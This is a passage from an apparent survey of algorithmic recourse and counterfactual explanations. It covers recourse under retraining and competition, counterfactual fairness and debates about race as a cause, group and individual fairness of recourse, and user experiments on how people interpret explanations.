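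They also tested the three kinds of advice in five artificial settings and one based on data about college grades. A third of the data for each refitted model came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of those people fell by about 80 percentage points after the refit if they had followed counterfactual explanations or minimal interventions. It did not fall for improvement-focused advice in any of the six settings. The drop for the other two methods varied by setting. For counterfactual explanations, it was 98 points in one artificial setting and 1 point in another. König and colleagues had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so these figures show what can happen when gaming is easy, not how often it would happen at a real college.

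### Who should keep the advice valid?

A decision-maker could protect applicants against later retraining of the model by recommending larger changes, which more of the possible new models would accept. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object that this puts the whole burden on applicants and pushes them to resemble the majority. They see recourse as an implicit contract, much like the promise Wachter and colleagues suggested.

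The lender can do its share when it retrains, because it can usually choose among several models that are about equally accurate. If a randomly chosen one would honour a person's advice with probability p, the chance that at least one of k such models would is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.5 and k = 10, this is 99.9%. The gain in practice is smaller because the lender has to use one model for everybody, and different people's advice may remain valid under different models. In experiments on 36 datasets, choosing the model that kept the most advice valid helped mainly where a moderate share would have remained valid anyway.

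Ganesh and colleagues trained the new models on other records from the original datasets, not on people who had followed the advice. If many people had gamed the old model, a new one that let the lender honour their advice would probably be less accurate, and the lender would have to choose between keeping the contract and predicting accurately. The contract is easier to keep when following the advice leads to improvement.

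### Limited places

People who improve may still be rejected if they are competing for a fixed number of places. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, considers a decision-maker that accepts a fixed share of applicants, such as the top 40%. The scoring model stays the same, and Jabbari assumes that the relationship between people's features and their qualifications does too. But if many rejected applicants raise their scores to the old cutoff, too many people reach it, and the decision-maker has to raise the cutoff or break ties at random.

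At most two-thirds of the rejected 60% could be accepted, and only by displacing everyone accepted before. In tests on four real and two artificial datasets, following advice to reach the old cutoff took effort but gave people little more chance of acceptance than doing nothing.

Jabbari's method predicts the new cutoff, sets higher targets and chooses which applicants to advise. On Californian income data, raising the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the acceptance rate among previously rejected applicants from 9.6% to 51.4%, but average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same well-chosen target achieved a similar acceptance rate with an average effort of 0.61.

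The results also depend on who gets the advice. In one artificial setting, extending it to everyone who could reach the old cutoff raised the average effort by half, from 0.148 to 0.223, while the acceptance rate rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Most of the extra effort went into applications that failed. A university could spare people that effort by not advising them, but they might prefer to be told their chance is slim and decide for themselves.

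## Fairness of decisions and fairness of recourse

An applicant whom a bank has refused may suspect that it would have approved them if they had been of a different sex or race. The easier of two ways to check is a flip test, which means changing only the protected attribute (a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which the law forbids discrimination) in the applicant's record and running the program again. The harder way is to work out the structural counterfactual, meaning what the applicant's whole record would have been if their protected attribute had been different, and run the program on that record.

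Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, based a definition of fairness on the second approach. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other features, U the background terms and Ŷ the program's prediction. The program is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

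Both sides take as given that the person has the features x and the attribute a. The left side is the probability of the prediction y as things are, and the right side is its probability had the person's attribute been a′. The background terms stay the same, but any feature that the attribute affects can change.

### Two lending rules

A made-up example shows that the two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose that yearly incomes, in thousands of pounds, follow the equation

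X := 40 + 10A + U,

where A is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. For the same U, people in group 1 earn 10 more. An applicant in group 0 earns 45, so their U is 5. Had they been in group 1, they would have earned 55.

The bank is considering two rules. Rule 1 approves anyone whose income is at least 50. Rule 2 approves anyone for whom X − 10A is at least 40, so it deducts 10 from the incomes of people in group 1 before applying the threshold.

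| | Actual record (A = 0, X = 45) | Flip test (A = 1, X = 45) | Structural counterfactual (A = 1, X = 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | refuses | refuses | approves |
| Rule 2 | approves | refuses | approves |

Rule 1 passes the flip test because it does not use A. But it is not counterfactually fair, because the applicant would have got the loan if they had been in group 1. Rule 2 is discriminatory by the flip test, even though it would give each applicant the same decision in either group. This is because X − 10A always equals 40 + U, so the rule depends only on U.

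The tests disagree because the flip test in effect compares the applicant with a different person. Someone in group 1 who earns 45 has a U of −5, while the applicant's U is 5. Kusner and colleagues make this point with the equation X = A + U, in which two people with the same X but different values of A must have different values of U.

This doesn't make the flip test wrong. Under Rule 2, the bank refuses an applicant in group 1 who earns 45 but lends to an applicant in group 0 with the same income. The first applicant has an obvious complaint, and only the flip test detects it. The complaint about Rule 1 is that the bank passes on a disadvantage that arose elsewhere. Which complaint is more serious probably depends on why group 1 earns more. If employers underpay group 0 for the same work, Rule 2 looks like a reasonable correction, but it is harder to defend if people in group 1 choose to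 work longer hours.

The legal test does not obviously settle the matter. In a 2020 decision about employment discrimination, quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". In the example, that could mean changing A and either keeping the income at 45 or letting it rise to 55.

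### Red cars and law students

A rule may have to use the protected attribute to be fair. Kusner and colleagues explain why with an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by car colour will overcharge them, even though it never asks about race.

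Let X be the preference for red cars, with X = αA + βU, and let the accident rate be Y = γU, where U is aggressiveness. If the insurer fits a straight-line model that uses both colour and race, the model's prediction is

(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU.

The second term subtracts the part of the colour preference that comes from race, as Rule 2 subtracted 10 from some incomes. This leaves aggressiveness, which is all the insurer needed to know.

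Ordinary model-fitting doesn't produce a fair result if the protected attribute also affects the outcome. Suppose members of one group default on loans more often because prejudiced employers won't hire them. A program that predicted every default correctly would still be counterfactually unfair, because its predictions would be different if these people belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues accept that a bank might find the requirement of counterfactual fairness unfair to itself, since it would have to lend more than the chances of repayment justify. They hope such lending would gradually change the conditions that cause the defaults, as affirmative action is meant to do.

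The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect, but often few exist. Kusner and colleagues had none when they predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students, because they assumed that race and sex affect both entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They tried two alternatives. In one, they assumed that a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, affects all the marks, and they estimated it. In the other, they subtracted from each student's marks the part predictable from race and sex, and used the remainder.

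The two fair models were slightly less accurate than the two ordinary ones. Their typical errors were 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every feature and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. Kusner and colleagues also generated imaginary versions of the students with a different race or sex. The ordinary models' predictions shifted when race changed but barely when sex changed, because sex had little effect on marks in the fitted equations.

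This check assumed that those equations were right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data and that even experiments cannot test all of the assumptions. The lending example has the same problem. Suppose U is spread symmetrically around 0 and incomes in group 1 are really 50 − U instead of 50 + U. The data would look the same, but our applicant would have earned 45 in group 1. Rule 1 would then treat this applicant the same in either group and Rule 2 would not, which reverses both verdicts.

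We could avoid this difficulty by requiring only that the program's average prediction be the same whether everyone's attribute were set to one value or the other. Kusner and colleagues reject this requirement because a program could meet it while discriminating heavily against half the people and in favour of the other half. This is a good reason to want an individual standard, but it doesn't make that standard any easier to verify.

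### Finding discrimination with explanations

Counterfactual explanations sometimes mention race, as one did for the black law student in Wachter and colleagues' experiment. In a criminal justice example from Shmueli and colleagues, researchers in causal inference ask whether a risk assessment program is biased against African-Americans, while a counterfactual explanation tells one defendant that the program would have rated them low-risk instead of high-risk if they had been over 30 and white.

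If both changes were needed to reverse the program's rating, the explanation shows that this defendant's rating depended on the entry for race. That may be enough for a complaint. It doesn't show how many other defendants are in the same position, or whether the defendant would have had the same criminal record if they had been white.

An explanation that leaves race out establishes much less. In the lending example, someone in group 0 whom Rule 1 refuses will learn that an income of 50 would have been enough. No explanation of Rule 1 will mention the applicant's group, although the rule is counterfactually unfair. Rule 2 refuses someone in group 1 who earns 45. Depending on the distance measure, that applicant might learn either that an income of 50 would have been enough or that belonging to group 0 would have been. Counterfactual explanations therefore miss the same unfairness that the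 flip test misses, and they can also miss some that it finds. Baron's applicant Alex, who suspected racial bias, could have received an explanation that didn't mention race even if the decision was biased.

Other methods compare many explanations, which can reveal differences that no single explanation would show. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) describes two such comparisons. Ustun and colleagues compared the changes that their method recommended to otherwise similar men and women. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh compared how much the members of different groups would have to change on average, which they called the "burden".

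*FlipTest* (2019) constructs a counterpart in the other group for a member of one group and checks whether the program treats the two alike. Despite its name, the method does not simply flip the attribute. It finds counterparts by optimal transport, which matches two populations so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. In the lending example, the natural match shifts everyone's income by 10, so our applicant's counterpart earns 55, just as in the structural counterfactual, and the method would flag Rule 1.

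The method needs no causal model, so it is much easier to use than a test of counterfactual fairness. But it would match 45 with 55 even if the true equation for group 1 were 50 − U, in which case the applicant would have earned 45. A counterpart is a comparable person from the other group, but not necessarily the person this applicant would have been.

### Can we change race and nothing else?

Holland argued that race and gender cannot be causes because nobody can assign them to people as treatments. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, worry instead that it's unclear what we are supposed to change. They describe three views of race. Essentialists think races are biological groups that differ in ancestry and bodily features. Sceptics think there are no races. Constructivists think that history and political power created racial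 categories, and that we still need the concept of race to fight injustice.

Counterfactual fairness makes no sense on the sceptical view, since there would be nothing to change. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that it also fits badly with constructivism, because on that view a person's race is bound up with a whole social order and we can't vary it separately. That leaves the biological view, which they regard as scientifically outdated and liable to entrench the associations that fairness researchers are trying to remove.

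Kusner and colleagues had anticipated some of this, calling it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "change someone's race" as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, experimenters who put different names on job applications change one aspect of race, namely how employers perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people also disagree about what they perceive as race, so a program's developers still have to say what they mean by it.

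Their other objection concerns how we judge similarity between worlds. On Lewis's theory, we evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the worlds most like ours in which its "if" clause is true. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" sounds true, but a world that has gone through a nuclear war is very unlike ours, so on this theory the closest world might be one in which the button didn't work. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage to Nora, who is Latina. Kasirzadeh and Smart think that people with different standpoints will disagree about which worlds in which she is not Latina are closest to ours. They want developers to write down which view of race they adopted, whom they consulted, what they held fixed and why, and what harm their choices might do.

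These objections are stronger against some statements than others. "If Nora had not been Latina, the bank would have given her the loan" can be a statement about the bank's program. If the program has a field for ethnicity, the bank can test the statement by changing the entry and running the program again, regardless of what race is. We need a theory of race when the statement is about Nora's life, or when we want to call the result discrimination.

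Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) criticize the causal models themselves in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments, women did about as well as men. Women had applied more often to competitive departments. Pearl's diagram of the case has a direct arrow from sex to admission, which represents discrimination, and a separate path from sex to admission through choice of department.

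For such cases, Kusner and colleagues offer a version of their definition that counts only the causal paths someone has judged unfair. They suggest that the path through department choice is acceptable if women freely chose the competitive departments.

To separate the paths, we have to assume that the model is modular, meaning that we can change one mechanism without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this. Suppose we drew a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass. Modularity would let us replace Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue for every Catholic, while "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so the relation is constitutive, like that between a water molecule and its hydrogen atoms, rather than causal, like that between a thrown rock and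 a broken window.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex is similar. The belief that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means in our society, not a separate effect of being male or female. One woman can study mathematics, just as one Catholic can skip Mass, but they object to treating the category and its social meaning as separate things that affect each other. They would instead draw diagrams of what makes up a category and then argue about which ways of acting on it are wrong. Kohler-Hausmann had earlier argued, in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), that calling something discrimination both describes and condemns it, so a causal test cannot detect discrimination without a moral theory.

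The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) makes a similar criticism of a passage in Pearl's book *Causality*. According to the passage, the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The post objects that "everything else" can't stay the same, because race isn't just skin colour.

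Weinberger (2023) gives one of the two main replies in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, arguing that tests for discrimination manipulate a signal of race rather than race itself. In a famous experiment that Mossé and colleagues describe, researchers sent employers résumés with names that sounded either white or Black, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The researchers only had to change the names, which constructivists can accept. Weinberger adds that sociology and moral judgement help decide what counts as a signal of race.

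In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann examine the related and widely held view that the effect of race is the effect of perceived race. They point out that the dispute has legal consequences, because some Supreme Court justices define one kind of racial discrimination as an outcome that race caused.

Mossé and colleagues argue that race itself can be a cause. They start with a bird that has learned to peck at red things. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly explain this by saying that the object is crimson or, in less detail, that it is red. We can't change the object from red to blue without also changing its shade, say from crimson to cyan, but nobody concludes from this that redness has no effects.

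Mossé and colleagues likewise treat race as a summary of many lower-level attributes and social relations. Changing someone's race means changing some of these, and the researcher has to state which ones count. The link between race and its components is still not modular, but Mossé and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because we should expect the two levels to change together.

This seems a good answer to the claim that social construction rules out causal models. It leaves open which features to include, as Mossé and colleagues acknowledge. In the lending example, someone still has to decide whether the extra 10 in income is an effect of belonging to group 1 or part of what belonging to it means, and that decision depends on moral judgements as well as facts.

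### Why one person and not another

People often complain about a decision by comparing themselves with someone else. Was it fair to hire Harry and not Barry? Chakraborti, Patra and Noble (2019), in *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning*, propose conditions for answering such questions. They adapt three kinds of contrast from Van Bouwel and Weber, the philosophers whom Miller's survey cites:

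| Contrast | Question about fairness |
|---|---|
| Between decisions | Is it fair to make this decision about a person instead of another one? |
| Between individuals | Is it fair to make this decision about one person and a different one about someone else? |
| Between times | Is it fair to make this decision about a person now and a different one later? |

In each case, the program must be counterfactually fair to the people involved and must assign a higher probability to the decision it made than to the alternative. When we compare two people, the program's decisions must also remain unchanged if we imagine that both had the same protected attribute.

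Their example is a company that uses a program to assign one employee to its London office and another to an office elsewhere, though both would prefer London. The company should also show that the first employee would still have scored higher for London than the second, by some minimum margin, if their protected attributes had been the same or swapped. Otherwise the second could reasonably ask why the company did not send them both to London.

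To test Rule 2 against the conditions, suppose Harry is in group 0, Barry is in group 1 and each earns 45. The rule approves only Harry. If both had been in group 0, Barry would have earned 35, and if both had been in group 1, Harry would have earned 55. In either case Rule 2 would still have approved only Harry, so the difference in treatment meets the conditions. Barry might still object that he and Harry have the same income.

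Chakraborti and colleagues say that counterfactual fairness concerns populations and that their version is needed for individuals. This is hard to reconcile with Kusner and colleagues' emphasis that counterfactual fairness is defined for individuals. The new part of Chakraborti and colleagues' version is the comparison between two people. It differs from a contrastive explanation in Miller's or Lipton's sense because it tests whether a contrast is fair without naming the difference that produced it. Although these questions are contrastive, answering them requires structural counterfactuals, and therefore a causal model of the people involved.

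### Equal approval and unequal effort

Even if a program approves two groups at the same rate, the people it refuses in one group may have to do far more to reverse the decision than those it refuses in the other. *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two people refused small business loans. One is advised to double their net worth and the other to take an inexpensive course in managing money. If one group tends to receive the harder advice, a lender could nominally offer its members recourse that they cannot use in practice.

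They measure a refused person's recourse, r, by the distance to the nearest record that the program would approve. This is the same search that produces a counterfactual explanation, but it keeps the distance and ignores the direction. The unfairness of recourse is then the gap between the two groups' averages:

| average r of refused people in group 0 − average r of refused people in group 1 |.

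Gupta and colleagues train classifiers to make few mistakes and keep this gap small. Training takes several rounds, because each adjustment to the classifier can change whom it refuses. They report that the method reduced the gap and kept the classifiers accurate. They also reject the complaint that it "lowers the bar for the disadvantaged", because people who make it assume that the bar was already in the right place.

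Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a simple example to separate fair recourse from fair prediction. Income, measured from its average, is

X := (2 − A) × U,

where U follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A program grants a credit card to anyone with X above 0, and we assume that this correctly identifies who should get one. Both groups have an average income of 0, but incomes in group 0 are spread twice as widely.

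The program approves half of each group and makes no mistakes, so it passes several standard statistical tests of fairness. It is also counterfactually fair, because X is positive exactly when U is, whatever the group. But the people it refuses in group 0 are about 1.6 units short of the threshold on average, compared with 0.8 in group 1. Someone in group 0 with a U of −1 needs 2 more units of income, but would have needed only 1 in group 1.

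Fair prediction therefore doesn't guarantee fair recourse, and fair recourse doesn't guarantee fair prediction if we measure recourse by averages. A bank could refuse 90% of one group and 10% of another, and everyone it refused could be £5,000 short.

### Counting the effects of actions

Gupta and colleagues' distance assumes that features can be changed independently, so it overstates the effort needed if, for example, a raise also increases savings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues replace it with the effort required by Karimi and colleagues' minimal intervention. Their group measure is again the gap between averages. Their individual measure is the largest gap found between the effort a person needs and the effort the same person would have needed had their protected attribute been different.

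Another of their examples shows that group averages can hide unfairness to individuals. Let U be 0 or 1 with equal probability. In group 1, X equals U, and in group 0, X equals 1 − U. The program approves people with an X of 1. It approves half of each group, and everyone it refuses is the same distance from approval, so the groups look equal. Yet every person would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

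Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that fair prediction and fair recourse are complementary and that neither implies the other. Under their individual measure, however, fair recourse does seem to require counterfactual fairness when decisions are yes-or-no, although counterfactual fairness still does not guarantee fair recourse. The measure counts the effort of someone who is already approved as zero. If changing a person's group would turn a refusal into an approval, the effort would therefore fall from a positive amount to zero, and the recourse would count as unfair.

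They also prove that recourse is individually fair if the program uses only features that the protected attribute does not affect, and if the available actions and their costs would be the same in any group. The second condition can easily fail, for example when the law or social pressure keeps members of one group out of certain jobs.

They tested these ideas on simulated data with three features. The table gives the results for one type of classifier in a setting where features affect one another along straight lines. (The gap in distance has its own units, while the last two columns both measure the effort of the minimal intervention.)

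| What the classifier used | Accuracy | Group gap in distance | Group gap in causal effort | Largest individual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features and the protected attribute | 89.5% | 1.18 | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| All features without the protected attribute | 89.4% | 1.61 | 0.61 | 2.11 |
| Gupta and colleagues' method | 66.8% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Only features that the attribute does not affect | 67.4% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 |
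| Those features, plus the background terms of the others | 89.6% | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0 |

Leaving out the protected attribute did not help. Gupta and colleagues' method narrowed all three gaps here but lost a lot of accuracy, although its accuracy stayed at about 90% in settings where approval depended nonlinearly on the features. The classifier in the last row is accurate and individually fair, but it used the true background terms, which a real lender would have to estimate from assumed equations. It also had the largest group gap in causal effort in the table, so individual fairness did not bring fairness between groups.

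### Ninety-two hours a week

Von Kügelgen and colleagues then applied their measures to Adult, a widely used set of over 45,000 American census records, using a causal graph from earlier research. Their classifier did not use sex, age or nationality and was 78.4% accurate. They took ten people with unfavourable predictions from each of the eight groups that these three attributes define, and computed what each person would have had to do to get a favourable prediction if they had belonged to each of the other seven groups.

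The group gap was 0.89 by distance and 33.32 by causal effort. Women from outside the US aged 38 or over were worst off on both measures. By distance, the gap was widest between them and American men of that age, and by causal effort, between them and American women of that age. For individuals, the average gap in causal effort was 24.32 and the largest was 61.53.

The largest gap was for one of these older non-American women, who had finished high school and worked 25 hours a week in sales without pay. The easiest action that would give her a favourable prediction was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67.0. If she had been an American man of the same age group, the recommendation would have been to attend professional school, at a cost of 5.5. Most of this gap comes from nationality, since the cost would have been 6.4 for her as an American woman and 61.7 as a non-American man.

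These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers measured effort. The effort score of 67 is 67 extra hours of work a week, while professional school counts for only 5 or 6. The gaps could be very different on a scale that rated a degree as harder than a few extra hours of work a week. The causal equations were also estimates. Even so, a lender should worry about a program that steers some people towards education and others towards a 92-hour week.

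### Changing the program or changing the circumstances

In the credit card example, no sensible change to the program can equalise the effort. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the bank would have to approve everybody or nobody to do so, because the inequality lies in people's incomes. They therefore consider subsidies for the poorer members of group 0. In one version, everyone in that group whose U is below −0.75 receives 1.5 units of income. For a person with a U of −1, this raises income from −2 to −0.5. The bank still refuses them, but they have much less to make up.

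This subsidy narrowed the gap most of any in that series, and it also cost the most. Society pays for it instead of the bank. A structural causal model lets a government simulate a policy before paying for it, though the result is only as good as the equations. We also can't use the model to decide whether it is right to help only the poorer members of one group, when people in the other group may be just as far from approval.

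Later researchers have studied the effects of recourse over time. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) compares Gupta and colleagues' method with another way of making recourse fairer in a simulation. Members of a group that needs longer to act are more likely to be judged by a retrained model. If applicants compete for a fixed number of places, as in Jabbari's 2026 study, two groups that start at the same average distance from the cutoff may end up with different chances of acceptance.

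*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes keeping protected attributes such as race and sex fixed and working out which other starting conditions would have led to a different outcome. Its fairness standard is that all groups should have the same opportunities to reach each outcome. A narrower version compares only people who received the same decision, such as applicants a bank refused. Keeping protected attributes fixed avoids the objection that we can't change race by itself, but somebody still has to decide which starting conditions to vary and how likely each was for a given person.

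## Experiments on whether people read explanations as causal claims

A counterfactual explanation can be true of a program and still mislead someone who takes it as a claim about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people make this mistake. They ran two online experiments with a total of 364 people from the UK and Ireland.

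### Office plants and penthouses

Participants imagined that their friend Tom wanted a higher salary and had asked for advice. They considered nine features, one at a time: having an advanced degree, working in the private or public sector, hours of sleep, owning a smart watch, owning an office plant, getting expensive haircuts, wearing expensive clothes, going skiing several times a year and renting a penthouse. Tešić and Hahn chose some features that seem to cause higher pay (a degree), some that seem irrelevant to it (a plant) and some that seem to result from it (a penthouse).

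In the first experiment, they randomly divided 93 people into three groups. The first group heard nothing about AI. The second learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also received a counterfactual explanation for each feature. For example, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

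Everyone then answered two main questions about each feature on a scale from 0 to 100. The expectation question asked whether they would expect employees with that feature to have a higher salary. The action question asked whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the feature "with the hope of increasing his salary".

People can answer the expectation question if they know which features go with high pay. To answer the action question, they need a view about what would happen if Tom changed something. The two questions correspond to seeing and doing, the first two levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Penthouse tenants probably earn more than most people, but renting a penthouse won't get Tom a raise. Someone who understands this should give a high answer to the expectation question and a low one to the action question, and participants' answers roughly followed that pattern.

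The groups compared as follows:

| Comparison | Expectation question | Action question |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone against no AI | different (p = 0.03) | no significant difference (p = 0.74) |
| Explanations against prediction alone | no significant difference (p = 0.36) | higher with explanations (p < 0.001) |
| Explanations against no AI | different (p = 0.002) | higher with explanations (p < 0.001) |

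So people became more willing to recommend a change only when they saw the explanations, although the explanations did not significantly alter their views about which features predict pay. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations affected people's beliefs about causes, and that a stronger belief in the features' predictive power can't explain this. The effect did not appear for the degree or the sector, which people were already inclined to recommend.

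The effect was small. Tešić and Hahn report an η² of 0.03, so the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in the answers. The p-values are probably too low. For the action question, the usual formula gives an η² of 0.03 only if we count all 837 answers (93 people times nine features) as if each came from a different person. One person's answers tend to be similar, so nine answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of nine people.

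### A warning about correlation

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 new people and added a warning. Half of each group read the warning before they began and saw a reminder before the questions. In the version for the explanation group, people read that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor can go with higher pay without causing it, and that the explanations also described correlations rather than what raises salaries.

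Among people who did not read the note, those who saw explanations were again the most willing to recommend changes. But this time, people who saw only the prediction also recommended changes more strongly than people who saw no AI (p < 0.001), and explanations raised this further (p = 0.02), according to pairwise tests in Tešić and Hahn's appendix. The finding that only explanations affect people's advice therefore holds for the first experiment but not the second.

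The note made people who saw explanations less willing to recommend changes (p = 0.01), leaving them about as willing as people who had seen only the prediction. The note had no significant effect on the other groups, or on anyone's answers to the expectation question.

However, people who had seen explanations and read the note still recommended changes more strongly than people who had seen no AI, with or without a note of their own (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001). The note's warning seems to have cancelled the added effect of the explanations, but not the effect of the prediction.

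Tešić and Hahn used the same kind of test in both experiments, so the results at p = 0.01 and p = 0.02 might not be significant in an analysis that accounted for each person answering nine times. The note also made it fairly obvious which answers the researchers thought were right, so some people may have switched to those answers without believing them.

The note's claim that "these are only correlations" is also not quite accurate, because a counterfactual explanation does identify a cause of the program's prediction. A more precise warning would be "This tells you what would change the program's prediction, not what would change your salary."

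### What did people mean by "recommend"?

Participants who recommended an office plant probably believed that it would raise Tom's pay, and not only that it would change the AI's prediction. The action question mentions the hope of a higher salary, and Tom would gain nothing from a more favorable prediction alone. Salary was a good topic for this reason. With loans, the prediction decides whether the applicant gets the money, so people could sensibly recommend a change that affects only the prediction.

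But people could have recommended the plant without thinking it would probably work. Participants read that they had found the AI system while looking for ways to help their friend. People usually assume that the answer to a request is relevant, so someone who asks for advice and hears about office plants may reasonably suspect that plants matter. A plant is also cheap, so even a slight chance of a raise might justify buying one. Tešić and Hahn tried to stop people from weighing costs by telling them, for some features, to assume that Tom had the resources. It would have been more direct to ask how much Tom's salary would change if he bought the plant.

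We also can't tell whether the counterfactual form was responsible. No group received a different kind of explanation, such as "The system predicted a low salary partly because Tom has no office plant", which might have had the same effect. The explanation group also knew more about the program than the prediction group. They learned that each feature could reverse the prediction by itself, whereas the prediction group read in their instructions that they did not know how important each feature was.

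Tešić and Hahn invented the features for the experiment. Few real programs would change their prediction in response to each of nine changes on its own, including a haircut. Without real data, we also can't check which of the participants' beliefs were false. Recommending a penthouse as a way to earn more is surely a mistake, but recommending more sleep might not be.

The results therefore give moderate evidence that such explanations can affect the advice people give about salaries, but they don't show how large the effect would be for loans or medical decisions. Tešić and Hahn expect a larger effect on unfamiliar topics, where people's prior beliefs are weaker. They also think that an explanation listing several changes might have less effect than the explanations in their experiments, which each named one.

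### "If" and "because"

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones by showing 127 people an imaginary app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses the person's weight, sex, units of alcohol, time spent drinking and whether their stomach is full. One group read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a third was told only that John was over the limit.

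Participants predicted the app's decision in 40 cases, with feedback and an explanation after each one, and then in 40 new cases without either. These are the average results for each group:

| | No explanation | "Because" | "If" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 59.0% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Satisfaction score | 25.86 | 22.79 | 27.83 |
| Trust score | 23.12 | 20.21 | 26.15 |

The "if" group made significantly more correct predictions than the group without explanations, but by fewer than four cases out of 80. The "because" group did not differ significantly from either. The "if" group was more satisfied with its explanations and trusted the app more than the "because" group did, but neither group differed significantly from the group without explanations in satisfaction or trust.

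The two sentences differed in more than the word "if". People who saw the counterfactual also read that three units would have been few enough, which could have helped them learn where the limit was.

Celar and Byrne matched the sentences more closely, for instance by comparing "if she had drunk fewer units" with "because she drank many units". They ran four experiments, using the alcohol app and an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical app used the same cases with unfamiliar technical labels. Participants first rated the explanations for 16 decisions and then judged 16 new cases without any explanations. In two experiments they predicted the app's decision, and in the other two they decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical themselves. "Accuracy" in the table means agreement with the app:

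| People | Task | Helpfulness ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | Predict the app's decision | "if" higher | no significant difference |
| 173 | Make one's own decision | no significant difference (p = 0.068) | "if" higher |
| 184 | Predict the decision of an app that is always wrong | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| 186 | Make one's own decision after seeing that app | no significant difference | no significant difference |

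The advantage of "if" in the second experiment appeared in eight of the 16 cases, while "because" did better in six. People made more accurate decisions with counterfactual explanations when the outcome was good, such as being under the limit, and with causal explanations when it was bad. A refused loan is a bad outcome, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer "if" when explaining a refusal to the applicant.

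In the experiment with the faulty app, people had just seen the app make 16 wrong decisions about drivers, but their predictions matched its later decisions only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Celar and Byrne think that people relied on their own knowledge of alcohol instead of what they had seen the app do. If so, they did the reverse of Tešić and Hahn's participants, who used facts about a program to give advice about the world.

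None of these experiments tested whether "if" leads people to see causes where there are none. Drinking more raises a person's blood alcohol level, so participants who read the alcohol explanations as claims about the world would have been right. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) adapted Celar and Byrne's first experiment to use language models instead of people, so its results can't tell us what an applicant would believe either.

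Two experiments in Dai (2025), *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, compared explanations of how things could have turned out differently in the past with explanations of how they could turn out differently in future. The two kinds helped people understand the app equally well and left them equally satisfied. "If you earn more, you will get the loan" sounds more like advice than "If you had earned more, you would have got it", but these results don't show whether the future tense makes people more confident that the advice will work.

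In five further experiments, Dai gave participants risky decisions in which most people typically choose the same option. When an AI system proposed the other option and gave a counterfactual explanation, participants switched to it. So such explanations can persuade people, which is a benefit only if the proposal is good.

Counterfactual explanations don't always improve people's judgement. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI system. People given ordinary counterfactual explanations, with a single changed value for each feature, did not estimate prices significantly better than people given none (p = 0.079). Explanations that gave a range of values improved the estimates. Neither kind made people significantly better at guessing what the AI would predict for a new house.

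### Following the explanation too closely

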